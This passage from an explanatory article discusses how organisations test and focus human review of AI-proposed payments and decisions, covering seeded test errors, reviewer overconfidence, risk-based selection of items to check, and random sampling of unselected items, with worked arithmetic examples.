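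Adding seeds also makes errors more common, so reviewers may be more alert than they would be without the test. If ten of the 10,000 real payments are wrong, for example, adding 60 seeds makes errors about seven times as common. The extra alertness is welcome if the seeding continues, but a one-off test could make review look better than it is in an ordinary month.

Organisations also have to keep test items from causing harm. Even if a reviewer approves them, a seeded payment must never reach the bank and a seeded denial must never reach a patient. The test items should also include some unusual but correct payments, to measure overcorrection. Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms at the airport because its system did not separate bags stopped by mistake from bags stopped for other reasons, such as large bottles of liquid.

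In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests sharing the results anonymously with the whole team and asking reviewers how confident they are in their checks. High confidence combined with low accuracy would suggest that they trust the software too much.

### Checking fewer items

Careful review can take more time than the software saves. Patrick Hall, who teaches at George Washington University's business school, gave American Banker the example of loan documents that an AI agent prepares in three minutes and a person takes 11 hours to verify. Many organisations therefore review only the riskiest outputs, often selected by value or by a risk score that software assigns.

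Suppose reviewers have 500 hours for 10,000 payments, of which 100 are wrong. If they check everything, they have three minutes for each payment and catch 40% of the errors. If they check only the 2,000 riskiest, they have 15 minutes for each and catch 80% of the errors among them. Suppose those 2,000 payments contain 70 of the 100 errors:

Check everything: 100 × 0.40 = 40 errors caught

Check the riskiest: 70 × 0.80 = 56 errors caught

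Selection also raises the error rate among the payments reviewers see from 1% to 3.5%, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. But nobody reviews the other 8,000 payments, so all 30 errors among them go through. If the riskiest 2,000 contained only 50 errors, the reviewers would catch 40, and selection would bring no benefit. The risk score is least likely to help with errors its designers did not anticipate. If the software that proposed the payments also assigns the scores, it may give low risk scores to payments it got wrong with high confidence.

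The organisation can detect this problem by also checking a random sample of the payments it did not select. Reviewing only the selected payments can't reveal it, because the missed errors are all among the unselected ones. A sample of 200 a month would take 50 of the 500 hours. If the risk score works as well as in the example, a year's sample should contain about nine errors. If the score is no better than chance, 80 of each month's 100 errors will be among the unselected payments, and a year's sample should contain about 24.
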